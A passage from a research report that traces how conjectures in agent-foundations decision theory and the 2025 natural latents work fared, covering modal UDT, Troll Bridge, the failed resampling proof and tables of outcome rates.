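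The theorem's weakness is that φ gives the agent the answer. Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version, which *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves. On any provably fair problem, modal UDT does at least as well as a given rival if modal UDT's axioms can prove what the rival does and what outcome it gets. Fallenstein and Herreshoff then showed that the axioms need not be tailored to the problem, because PA with enough layers of consistency axioms settles every sentence involved. The number of layers needed still depends on the problem and the rival.

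### Problems built against the agent

A LessWrong contributor called drnickbone had already shown that no single agent can be best on every fair problem. For any decision theory T, one can define a problem that gives the second-best outcome to every agent that takes the action T would take in that same problem, and the best outcome to every other agent. The definition is circular, but a standard fixed-point theorem of provability logic shows that it makes sense. The problem is fair because the outcome depends only on the agent's action. T gets the second-best outcome, while a trivial program that always takes some other action gets the best.

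Choosing at random does not help the decision procedure T if the problem can compute how likely T is to take each action. With three or more actions, the problem can reward whichever one T is least likely to take.

The two results are compatible. For every provably fair problem, some version of modal UDT is best, but no single version is best on every fair problem. A version with stronger axioms can work out what T does and act differently, but someone can build a problem against that version too. The claim that one updateless agent is best on all fair problems is coded "refuted then repaired", with Christiano's comparison with a known rival as the repair. The code is a little uncertain because the claim circulated in several wordings, not as one dated conjecture.

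### Proofs that mislead the agent

Modal UDT avoids the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem because it looks for the best outcome first, but other proof-based agents are vulnerable to them. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that receives proofs from a separate program and acts on any valid proof that an action is best. Action 1 yields 5 and the alternative yields 10. The separate program searches only for a proof of X, the sentence "action 1 yields 5, and anything else yields at most 5". As in the five-and-ten problem, X would be true if it were provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable, and the agent takes action 1. An agent that checks every proof can therefore still be led to a worse action by whoever chooses which proofs it receives.

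The search order can cause the same failure even if no one designed it to. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies an agent that goes through a list of possible payoffs for each action and records the first one it can prove. Suppose the list for the ten-dollar bill starts with 0 and the list for the five-dollar bill starts with 5. If PA proved that the agent does not take the ten, the agent would record 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and would take the five. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent does not take the ten, and the agent takes the five.

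Benson-Tilsen proved that a search order guarantees the best action, whatever the payoffs are, if and only if every list starts with a payoff at least as high as any possible one. The chicken rule (take any action you prove you won't take) has the same effect. He found the rule unsatisfying, since the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent that can edit its code would keep it.

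### A predictor weaker than the agent

Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which extra computing power hurts the agent. The predictor cannot simulate the agent and relies on general reasoning about it, but the agent can simulate the predictor. In one formal model, the predictor searches for proofs up to a fixed length in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent will take only that box. The agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic without a limit, starting with the highest payoff.

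1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can trace it to the end and prove whether the box is full.
2. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. That is the highest possible payoff, so the agent takes both.
3. If the box is empty, the best payoff PA can prove is the $1,000 for taking both, so the agent again takes both.
4. ZFC has a short proof of all this, so the predictor leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

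A program that always took one box would have received the million. The agent also succeeds if it uses ZFC and the predictor uses PA, instead of the reverse. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so the agent can rely on the predictor's proofs and prove that the box is full exactly when it takes one box.

The optimality theorem does not cover the failure, because the payoff for taking one box depends on how easily the predictor can prove things about the agent's code. Taking both boxes may be right given what the agent knows, since PA cannot prove that the predictor's reasoning is consistent. A difficulty for this defence is that the agent proves that taking one box would pay nothing. Slepnev, who had formalised a similar case in 2011, wanted a general theory that would handle the problem automatically, and observed that the existing versions of UDT did not specify when an agent should stop thinking.

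### A bet against causal decision theory

Causal and evidential decision theory give opposite advice in Newcomb's problem, but Demski has argued that they must give a rational agent the same advice. Causal decision theory uses an action's counterfactual expectation, which is what the agent thinks it would get by taking the action, while evidential decision theory uses the conditional expectation, which is what the agent would expect on learning that it will take the action. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski claims that a bookmaker can take money from any agent for whom the two expectations differ.

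His small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in one box and either $10 or nothing in the other, shows how such bets can work. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both. Its conditional expectation for taking both is $1. A causal agent treats the contents as fixed, so its counterfactual expectation for taking both is $6 (1 + 0.5 × 10).

1. Before the choice, the bookmaker pays the agent 1.1 cents for a promise of one per cent of its winnings if it takes both boxes. If it takes one box, the deal is off. The agent expects the promise to cost 1 cent, so it accepts.
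2. As the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to release it from the promise for 5.9 cents if it takes both boxes. By its counterfactual expectation the promise costs 6 cents, so it accepts again.
3. If the agent takes both boxes, it has lost 4.8 cents on the two deals. If it takes one, it has gained nothing.

The stakes are small so that the deals do not affect the choice. If the counterfactual expectation were the lower one, the bookmaker would buy and sell in the opposite order.

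The argument works only if the agent is unsure what it will do until the last moment. An agent certain to take both boxes expects $1 by either calculation, and the bookmaker gains nothing. The expected loss also shrinks as the action becomes less likely, which *Dutch-Booking CDT*, the first version of the argument, acknowledged. This matters because conditional expectations for unlikely actions can be very strange. In one reader's example, an agent slightly prefers the left path and would take the right one only if damaged by a cosmic ray. The right path has a utility of −10 and the damage has a utility of −1,000. The conditional expectation for the right path is therefore −1,010, although an undamaged agent would lose only 10 by taking it.

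A causal agent that saw the second offer coming could also refuse the first. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) avoids this objection with a case involving a single choice. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are 75 per cent accurate. She cannot have predicted that the buyer would buy both, so a causal agent must think at least one box is at least 50 per cent likely to contain $3. It values that box at $1.50 or more, so it buys a box. But whichever box it buys contains the money only a quarter of the time and is worth 75 cents on average.

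Even if the two expectations must agree, that does not show that the evidential answer is right. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz discusses philosophers who think that a deliberating agent should not treat its acts as evidence about the past. On that view, evidential decision theory also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Others think the evidential answers are sometimes plainly bad. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein offer a new case to support David Lewis's charge that the theory recommends managing the news, though they concede that Newcomb's problem does not prove the charge.

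### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat's counterexample to the proof-length conjecture is also a problem for agents that rely on conditional expectations, and *Troll Bridge* retells it as a story. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10. In the simplest version, which has the same structure as the original example, the troll blows up the bridge only if PA is inconsistent, and an agent that acts on proofs in PA stays put. The problem is provably fair, so by the optimality theorem the agent can get across if it adds the axiom that PA is consistent. But this agent would also stay put if the troll tested the consistency of the stronger system.

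An agent that weighs risks should do better. Suppose it assigns probability 0 to anything its logic refutes, and has a chicken rule that makes it cross if it assigns probability 0 to crossing. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays put if the two are tied. The troll strikes only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it loses 10".

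1. Suppose B is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of B, so crossing cannot have had the higher expected payoff. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent loses 10.
4. So if B is provable, B is true. The agent's logic can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it proves B.

The agent does not cross, even if it thinks the chicken rule is very unlikely ever to apply. It still does not cross if the loss is reduced from 10 points to a millionth of a point. An agent based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 points each time, and then stop crossing when it finds the proof.

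One commenter thought this reasoning was sane, since an agent that can cross only by being inconsistent should not cross. The reply compared the agent to a chess player who rejects a move without looking at the position, because he assumes that only a lunatic would make it and that a lunatic would also play the rest of the game badly. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied agents that learn the value of each action from experience, without any logical reasoning. *Troll Bridge* points out that such a learner can cross if it starts out optimistic enough, so the Löbian trap is a danger only to agents that reason logically.

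*Action-guiding counterfactuals* (Pruss, 2026) describes a similar puzzle in philosophy. Alice knows all about human affairs and is by nature unable to lie. It seems to follow that if she said there was no poverty, there would be none. Yet it would be absurd for her to say so in order to end poverty. She reasons from her statement back to the facts that determine it, much as the agent reasons from crossing back to a fault in its own logic.

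The agents in Benson-Tilsen's result need something like the chicken rule to be sure of avoiding spurious proofs, but in Troll Bridge the chicken rule produces a new spurious proof.

### Demski's forecast

Demski published *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* on 9 April 2021. He had considered the problem "mostly settled" for about a year, provided some mathematics worked out. He wrote that the directions he listed had a "high chance of basically solving the problem of counterfactuals", including logical counterfactuals. He also said he was somewhat less confident because he had no detailed theory yet.

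He proposed making counterfactual expectations a separate part of the agent's beliefs instead of computing them from conditional expectations. The two would have to agree in real situations but could differ inside a hypothetical argument. In Troll Bridge, a proof of B would lower the conditional expectation for crossing but not the counterfactual one. The agent might then cross for a good reason, so line 2 of the argument fails and B is never proved. The two expectations therefore need never differ in practice.

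Demski hoped that learning would bring them together, but his own Newcomb example shows the difficulty. One hypothesis in the agent's market of beliefs treats the boxes' contents as fixed, and another expects $10 for taking one box and $1 for taking both. Suppose the agent takes one box and finds $10. The first hypothesis now implies that taking both would have paid $11. Nobody observes what taking both would have paid, so the error can persist, and the better hypothesis may lose the money it bet on the untaken action. Demski suggested bets that the market refunds when their condition turns out false, as long as proofs like that of B could not move their prices, but he had not constructed such bets.

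A commenter objected that a troll could test the consistency of whatever system produced the counterfactuals, and the proof would work again. Demski answered that his system could be too weak for that proof, but he agreed that the concern was serious and that the wrong starting beliefs might bring the problem back.

A month before Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy had said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that her rival approach, infra-Bayesianism, "basically solves all the paradoxes", including Newcomb's problem. Infra-Bayesianism uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Demski doubted that it gave any insight into Troll Bridge, because infra-Bayesian agents need not respect logic. When Kosoy asked for a case in which this would make an agent fail, he had none and said that failure was not his point. Kosoy wanted a solution to give guarantees about how well an agent performs, and Demski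 also wanted it to explain how a logical reasoner gets the answer right.

By 2025 Demski's published work had moved towards self-trust. The agents in *Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, still evaluate actions by conditional expectation. In January 2026, commenters on *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* still treated logical counterfactuals as unsolved. One pointed to a newer approach, MUPI, in which an agent is uncertain which program it is and updates on its own action as evidence. This avoids the need to define logical counterfactuals.

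The forecast is coded "open". A scorer who counted only work on Demski's proposal might consider coding it "abandoned", since five years have passed. Demski set no deadline, and a "high chance" is compatible with failure, so the outcome so far is only mild evidence of overconfidence. The mathematical claim behind the forecast, that a suitable learner's counterfactual expectations will converge to its conditional ones while it still crosses the bridge, is also open.

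### What a proof cannot settle

Once the agent and the problem are specified, what the agent does and what it receives are mathematical facts. The optimality theorem, the problems built against an agent and the Troll Bridge argument all concern such facts. So does a theorem by Bell and colleagues that value-based learners can converge only to a "ratifiable" policy, one that chooses only actions that are optimal given that policy. Whether an agent that ends up poorer has therefore chosen badly is not a mathematical question.

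The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the critics' strongest argument, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An agent that sees the million can take both boxes and be certain of $1,000 more than if it took one. Schwarz accepts that people who take one box usually end up richer, but he does not think this makes it rational to leave the $1,000 behind. The loss is more obvious in counterfactual mugging, which Demski and colleagues use to introduce UDT. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. The policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so a UDT agent pays, even though it has already seen heads and knows it will get nothing in return.

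Defenders reply that one should judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent that has it. A causal agent that expected to meet the predictor would want to modify itself to take one box. Demski and colleagues regard a theory that recommends its own replacement as in some sense inconsistent. They prove that if a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour, the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is almost immediate, because every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that behaves identically without it and therefore has the same value. They do not find the result very satisfying, because the agent makes all its decisions at the start and never has to trust a later one.

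A critic can accept that theorem and still argue that making oneself irrational is sometimes rational. The reply is more persuasive to a designer who must choose a program before any predictor examines it, while Schwarz's argument is more persuasive to someone who can already see the million. No counterexample could decide between them, so this report gives no outcome code to the 2026 claim that functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, is "correct".

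## Checking a claimed proof: the natural latents theorem of 2025

John Wentworth and David Lorell published their resampling theorem in August 2025 with a complete proof. The theorem was a purely mathematical claim, so a single counterexample was enough to refute it about two months later. It belonged to a research programme about latent variables, which are quantities that an agent infers from its observations but never observes directly.

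Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) uses the temperature of a gas as an example. Measuring any one small region gives a very good estimate of the temperature. Once the temperature is known, measuring one region gives almost no further information about regions far from it. Wentworth calls the first property redundancy and the second mediation, and a latent variable with both is a natural latent.

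He expects different minds to arrive at such variables and to be able to translate between them. Suppose Alice's latent accounts for everything two observations X₁ and X₂ have in common, and Bob's latent can be read off from either observation alone. Bob's latent then contains only information that the observations share, so Alice's latent determines it. When these conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about Bob's latent given Alice's is at most the sum of the errors.

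The argument assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observations. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a counterexample in which the argument fails because the agents' predictions differ very slightly. A latent constructed by resampling still worked in that counterexample, so resampling looked useful.

### Stochastic and deterministic latents

Let X₁ and X₂ each record 500 rolls of the same biased die. The die's bias is approximately a natural latent, because either set of rolls gives nearly as good an estimate of it as both together. But even all 1,000 rolls leave the later digits of the bias uncertain. Wentworth and Lorell call this kind of latent stochastic. A deterministic natural latent has almost no uncertainty left once either X₁ or X₂ is known. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* shows that such a latent is approximately unique.

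Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one with a comparable error. This is easy to prove when the error is zero. The possible pairs of observations then fall into separate blocks, with X₁ and X₂ independent inside each block. Either observation determines the block, so the block's label is a deterministic natural latent. The approximate case was much harder, and they spent most of four months on it.

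### The theorem and its proof

Their attempted proof began with resampling, which replaces a latent Λ with a new variable Λ′ drawn from the distribution of Λ given X₂ alone. Once X₂ is known, X₁ provides no further information about Λ′. The question is whether X₁ alone is still nearly as informative about Λ′ as both observations together.

Errors here are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. The divergence of Q from P is the sum of P ln(P/Q) over all outcomes, so it becomes large if Q assigns a tiny probability to an outcome that is common under P. Λ has two redundancy errors, one for predicting it from X₁ alone instead of from both observations, and one for predicting it from X₂ alone. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) claimed that if both errors are at most ε, the error for predicting Λ′ from X₁ is at most 9ε.

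The claim is plausible because X₂ contains nearly all the information about Λ that the two observations contain together. Sampling Λ′ from the distribution of Λ given X₂ should therefore give nearly the same joint distribution as the original Λ, with nearly the same properties. Wentworth and Lorell called the claim intuitive but "surprisingly tricky to prove". Their proof had three steps.

1. Replace Λ with a variable that equals Λ with probability p and is otherwise a fixed blank. This multiplies every error by p, so a counterexample with large errors would give another with errors as small as one likes. It is enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors.
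2. For tiny errors, replace the KL divergence with twice the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all outcomes. This is the square of an ordinary straight-line distance.
3. Go from X₂'s probabilities for Λ to those of both observations together, then to X₁'s probabilities for Λ, and finally to X₁'s probabilities for Λ′. Each stage has an average length of at most √(ε/2), so the whole path is at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring and doubling gives 9ε.

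On 22 August, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* built on this result. Its proof started from a resampled latent, improved it until no error could be reduced without increasing another, and then merged latent values that gave the same predictions. Without resampling, optimised latents often lacked the structure the proof needed. Two weeks later, the forum version of *Natural Latents* cited the new theorem when explaining why the paper used deterministic latents.

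### How it failed

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood were trying to improve the factor of 9 when they found a distribution in which the error grew by a factor of more than 10. A simplified distribution of the same kind shows what goes wrong. Half the time, X₁ and X₂ are both 1 and Λ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Nearly all the rest of the time, all three are 0. With a tiny probability m, X₁ is 0, X₂ is 1 and Λ is 0.

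X₁ alone predicts Λ as well as X₁ and X₂ together, so the error for X₁ is zero. Given X₂ alone, Λ is a coin flip in the rare disagreements, so the error for X₂ is about 0.69m. If Λ′ is drawn from the distribution of Λ given X₂, then Λ′ is 1 in half of the disagreements, which is almost impossible given X₁. The new error is roughly (m/2) ln(1/m), where ln(1/m) grows without limit as m approaches zero.

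| Probability of disagreement, m | New error divided by the larger original error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.7 |
| 1 in a million | 9.7 |
| 1 in a billion | 14.7 |
| 1 in 10³⁰ | 49.6 |

The theorem also assumed that every combination of values has positive probability, but giving the missing combinations extremely small probabilities hardly changes these ratios.

In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell worked out a limit for a family of counterexamples with three adjustable numbers, b, c and r. One distribution with this limit lets the disagreement above occur with Λ = 0 with probability rb and with Λ = 1 with probability b, and gives each of the three other unlikely combinations probability c. If b = 10c and c shrinks to zero, the new error divided by the sum of the old ones approaches

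5(r + 1)/11.

Since r can be as large as one likes, no constant could replace the 9.

The mistake was in step 2. The approximation holds only if P/Q is close to 1 for every outcome. Step 1 makes the errors small by shrinking both probabilities by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Suppose a rare outcome has probability z/2 under P and z/1,000,000 under Q, and the only other outcome is the blank. For small z, the divergence is about 6.1z but the approximation gives about 1.0z, so it is too low by a factor of about six however small z gets.

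Wentworth at first thought the problem might not be fatal, because the neglected third-order term also goes to zero. But the second-order term goes to zero at the same rate, so the third-order term never becomes small relative to it. Step 3 is sound, and it proves the 9ε bound for errors measured by squared Hellinger distance.

### What a numerical check needs

Wentworth and Lorell had found counterexamples similar to Gillen and Harwood's and attributed them to numerical error. Gillen at first did the same. He wrote, "I was totally convinced it was a numerical error", and spent a full day looking for the bug in his code. By then he and Harwood had worked through the proof and felt confident of every step. They kept investigating because they wanted numerical support for a tighter bound before trying to prove one, so they needed to know which numbers to trust.

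The outside check by Gillen and Harwood helped for a fairly specific reason, which is that they had a goal they could not reach without explaining the anomaly. Being outsiders did not protect them, because they were just as convinced by the proof.

The violation could plausibly have been a rounding error, since the calculation takes logarithms of ratios between very small numbers. Gillen and Harwood repeated it in SymPy, a program for symbolic and high-precision mathematics, and the violation remained. But SymPy sometimes lost precision without warning, which caused several significant errors in their divergences. A suspicious result is therefore worth checking with a second program or, better, by hand. Here, the formula 5(r + 1)/11 is enough to confirm the violation without decimal arithmetic.

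The choice of parameters mattered even more, because a search over ordinary-looking distributions would have supported the false theorem. Wentworth and Lorell had published a plot of the worst errors their optimiser could find. At its steepest point, the old errors summed to about 0.005 and the new error was about four times that sum. In the simplified example, old errors of that size give a ratio of a little over 3, and the ratio passes 9 only once the observations disagree in as few as about two cases in a million.

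Testing the limiting formula with numbers that seem extreme can still mislead. Lorell's test code used r = 20,000,000, b = 10⁻⁹⁰ and c = 10⁻⁹¹. With these values, the distribution described above gives a ratio of about 137, although the limit for that r is about 9 million. A checker should vary such probabilities by powers of ten to see whether the ratio levels off.

The two teams also had to agree on what they were measuring. When Wentworth and Lorell tried to reproduce a reported ratio of more than 9.77, they got about 3.4 because they had divided by the sum of the original errors, while Gillen and Harwood had divided by the largest.

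### Attempts at repair

After a few days, Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80 per cent likely that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk" of their theory. Gillen was more hopeful. He had spent much of a week looking for counterexamples to the larger conjecture, and the best deterministic latent he found always had an error within a factor of two of the best stochastic latent's error.

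One attempted repair was a conjecture they called chainability. Forcing a distribution to satisfy one of the conditions exactly introduces some error. They conjectured that forcing it to satisfy two conditions in turn introduces at most a fixed multiple of their separate errors combined. A quick numerical test suggested that the multiple was 1 in the case they had written down, a redundancy condition and mediation. Lorell soon found numerically that the most general version, for any set of such conditions, was false.

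They did prove the version for the two redundancy conditions, after some back and forth with a language model. Let P be the original distribution, Q the version in which Λ depends only on X₁, and S the version in which it depends only on X₂. Let R be the result of forcing S to depend only on X₁. Writing D(P‖Q) for the divergence of Q from P, the theorem is

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

The proof splits D(P‖R) into D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖R), and shows that averaging cannot make D(Q‖R) larger than D(P‖S).

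The resampling theorem needed a bound on D(S‖R) instead. D(P‖R) weights each outcome by how often it happened originally, while D(S‖R) weights it by how often it happens after resampling. In the simplified counterexample, Λ is never 1 under P when the observations disagree, but under S it is 1 in half of the disagreements. The case that combines a redundancy condition with mediation also holds, and the multiple is indeed 1. Forcing Λ to depend only on X₂ leaves the joint distribution of X₂ and Λ unchanged. After mediation is forced as well, the total error is therefore the original mediation error plus the divergence between the old and new joint distributions of X₁ and Λ. That divergence is at most the original redundancy error, because ignoring a variable (here X₂) never increases a divergence. The general chainability conjecture is still coded "refuted", since these two cases cover only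 a small part of it.

On 31 October 2025, Lorell proved a resampling theorem for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares P and Q with their average instead of with each other. The average gives every outcome at least half the probability that P or Q gives it, so the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. Its square root also behaves like a distance, which allows an argument much like the old step 3. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, the new redundancy error is at most

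(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)²,

where ε₁ is the original error for the observation used in resampling and ε₂ is the error for the other. If both equal ε, the bound is 9ε, the same factor as in the false theorem. A similar bound holds for mediation, which the earlier theorem had not covered.

Lorell was unsure whether the KL divergence was the right way to measure error. A commenter defended it, arguing that it measures how much worse prediction or compression gets when it relies on the wrong distribution, which gives minds a reason to keep it low. Another commenter had a language model write a search for counterexamples to the new theorem. The search found none, but the commenter had not read the code. Ordinary searches had also failed to refute the false theorem, so this result adds very little support to the proof.

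### Where the larger conjecture stands

A counterexample to the conjecture about deterministic latents would have to rule out every deterministic latent. In the comments on *$500 Bounty Problem*, a reader described a distribution in which seven candidate latents all had more than five times the stochastic error, but an eighth had only about 2.5 times. By January 2026, Gillen and Harwood had searched small cases extensively and found no reliable factor above about 1.82.

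Lorell spent about a month getting language models to write his August 2026 proof in Lean. It does not repair the old proof. The theorem states that, for any two observations with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error (the sum of its redundancy and mediation errors) at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. According to the comments on *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, others have since reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, and one commenter has proved a version for any number of observations.

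The conjecture is coded "proved as stated", because a fixed constant is a fair reading of "comparable". The bounty's terms were stricter, since a factor of 2 or 3 would be fine but a much larger one might need a judgement call. The theorem's factor of 96 gives a weak bound for small systems. If each observation is a single bit, a latent that never varies has a total error of at most 1 bit, so the theorem adds nothing unless the stochastic latent's total error is below about 0.01 bits. Lorell gave no proof in ordinary prose, because he thought the machine-written one was unfit for readers. He expects a proof with a nearly optimal constant to explain much more about why the theorem is true.

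A commenter who had worked on the constant wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent's mediation error could not exceed the stochastic one's at all. Another commenter posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5, a language model, and the first agreed that this version was false. In the counterexample, X₁ is a fair coin flip and X₂ is a copy that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The stochastic latent reveals X₁ once in every hundred cases and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits and its redundancy error is 0.005 bits. A latent that is always blank has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, slightly more than the stochastic one's. Any other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times the stochastic one's, and this factor grows without limit as the stochastic latent reveals X₁ less often. The counterexample does not refute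 Lorell's theorem, because that theorem concerns the total error, which is 0.530 bits for the stochastic latent and 0.531 for the blank one.

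## Counting the outcomes and comparing them with mathematics

The natural latents theorem and related cases bring the number of traced cases to 32, counting each conjecture and its revisions as one case. In 21 of them, somebody committed to an answer by stating a claim, favouring one answer to a question or mentioning an expectation in passing. The other 11 cannot be used to measure how often researchers guessed right, because seven are questions whose authors did not say which answer they expected and four are hopes for a line of research.

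### Claims whose authors committed to an answer

| Date | Claim | Kind | Outcome code | Time to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Slepnev's two proof-searching programs cooperate | Claim | Proved after restatement | 9 years |
| No single date | One updateless agent is best on every fair problem | Claim | Refuted then repaired | Unclear |
| 2014 | The theorems about FairBot and PrudentBot hold for programs with limited searches | Claim | Open | |
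| 2014 | Garrabrant's adjustment process converges to a particular distribution | Claim | Abandoned | |
| 2014–15 | A time-limited Solomonoff method passes the Benford test | Claim | Refuted | About a year or less |
| 2015 | Every method that scores and samples programs in that way fails the test | Claim | Abandoned | |
| 2015 | A much shorter proof marks a legitimate counterfactual | Claim | Refuted | Under 4 months |
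| 2015 | Eisenstat's counterexample has a stronger version that is straightforward to build | In passing | Proved as stated | Months |
| 2016 | Bayesian updating on proofs converges, at best, for well-chosen orders | In passing | Refuted | 1 to 2 years |
| 2016 | Limiting the adversary's computing power is unlikely to protect a reasoner that updates on provability | In passing | Abandoned | |
| 2019 | Suitable values for counterfactual induction always exist | Claim | Abandoned | |
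| 2021 | Learned counterfactual expectations converge to conditional ones while the agent still crosses the bridge | Claim | Open | |
| 2022 | A self-referential proof can replace the self-referential sentence in Löb's theorem | Favoured answer | Open | |
| 2022 | DUPOC defects against CUPOD, which cooperates | Favoured answer | Proved after restatement | 4 years |
| 2022 | Two DUPOCs can run on an ordinary computer and cooperate | Favoured answer | Open | |
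| 2022 | DIMCID and CooperateBot both cooperate | Claim | Refuted | 4 years |
| 2023 | Payor's lemma holds in a self-referential probabilistic logic | Claim | Open | |
| April 2025 | A stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one | Claim | Proved as stated | 16 months |
| August 2025 | Resampling conserves redundancy | Claim | Refuted then repaired | 2 months |
| October 2025 | Any set of the natural latent conditions is chainable | Claim | Refuted | Weeks |
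| August 2026 | The best constant in Lorell's theorem is about 1.838 | In passing | Refuted | Months |

The table leaves out theorems published with their proofs, problems the field inherited from game theory, and claims about which decision theory is rational. It also leaves out the assumption that the first digits of certain huge numbers look random, which Garrabrant used only to supply an example.

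Each time is measured from the first public statement of a conjecture to the first public outcome, and publication can lag behind the work. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, which settled Slepnev's conjecture, was published in 2019, but MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) included a "belated" announcement of it.

Three of the refutations are open to dispute. The failure of the Solomonoff method is certain only for restricted lists of questions. The suspicion about Bayesian updating was never stated as a dated, carefully worded claim. The evidence against Lorell's constant is a figure from a commenter.

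The other eleven entries cannot count as right or wrong guesses, but they show which kinds of question got answers.

| Date | Question or hope | Kind | Outcome code | Time to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | An agent can trust successors that reason as it does | Hope | Open | |
| August 2015 | Does a uniformly coherent predictor exist? | Question | Proved after restatement | Under 8 months |
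| August 2015 | Can one also pass the generalised Benford test? | Question | Proved after restatement | 13 months |
| March 2017 | Is there a topological space of all agents? | Question | Answered in spirit | 8 months |
| 2018 | Eisenstat's prior can be made to learn general patterns | Hope | Abandoned | |
| 2021 | Demski's directions basically solve counterfactuals | Hope | Open | |
| 2022 | What do CUPOD and CIMCIC do against each other? | Question | Open | |
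| 2022 | What do DUPOC and DIMCID do against each other? | Question | Proved as stated | 4 years |
| 2022 | Is there a bounded PrudentBot? | Question | Open | |
| August 2025 | The natural latents theorem underpins most later work | Hope | Open | |
| 2026 | Can a deterministic latent always match a stochastic one's mediation error? | Question | Refuted | Months |

Five of the seven questions have been answered, but none of the four hopes has been resolved. Most of the questions were precise enough for a proof to settle, whereas a hope such as "an agent can trust its successors" can remain unresolved after any number of partial results.

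### The share that held up

By a strict standard, a claim held up only if somebody proved it, either as stated or after restating it for a reason other than a counterexample. Of the 12 resolved claims, 4 meet that standard: Slepnev's cooperating programs, Eisenstat's remark about his own counterexample, the guess about DUPOC and CUPOD, and the natural latents conjecture. Eisenstat's remark was the easiest of these to get right, since he was predicting what he could build himself. A lenient standard also includes the two claims that researchers repaired after a counterexample, which makes 6 of 12.

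Twelve cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If every rate from 0 to 1 is assumed to be equally likely beforehand, the strict count gives a 95 per cent probability that the underlying rate is between 0.14 and 0.61. The lenient count gives a range of 0.25 to 0.75.

Nine more claims have no known outcome, four of them classed as abandoned and five as open. They are missing data, because each is true or false whether or not anyone finds out. A fair estimate therefore gives a range, from the rate if all nine are false to the rate if all nine are true.

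| Treatment of claims without an outcome | Strict coding | Lenient coding |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them all out | 4 of 12 (33%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Include abandoned claims, all false | 4 of 16 (25%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Include abandoned claims, all true | 8 of 16 (50%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| Include abandoned and open claims, all false | 4 of 21 (19%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Include abandoned and open claims, all true | 13 of 21 (62%) | 15 of 21 (71%) |

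The range from 19 to 71 per cent is wide, and narrowing it would require proofs or counterexamples for the nine claims rather than more careful statistics.

The success rate also depends on when the outcomes are counted. At the start of December 2025, only eight of these claims had outcomes, and the strict rate was 2 of 8. Refutations tended to arrive sooner than proofs. Four of the six outright refutations took about a year or less, but only one of the four successes did. A batch of recent conjectures will therefore look worse at first than it does later, when slower proofs such as Lorell's have had time to appear.

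### Why researchers dropped lines of work

People lost interest in the four abandoned claims mostly for reasons unrelated to whether they were true. Garrabrant and Demski decided that the adjustment process was a bad proposal even if it converged. Once Garrabrant had an algorithm that passed the Benford test, he had less need to prove that a whole family of other methods failed it. Eisenstat's prior likewise made Demski's guess about weak adversaries less pressing. People seem to have stopped discussing the claim about counterfactual induction. Assuming that all four claims were false therefore seems too harsh, though nothing suggests that all four were true either.

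Institutional decisions also shaped the record. According to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), agent foundations was a main focus of the institute from 2013, and in 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to new, engineering-heavy research directions. In 2021 and 2022 it gave agent foundations only smaller-scale support while it looked for better plans, and in 2023 it began to put policy and communications first. The dates in the tables fit this history, with ten of the 32 entries from 2014 to 2016 and only three from 2017 to 2020.

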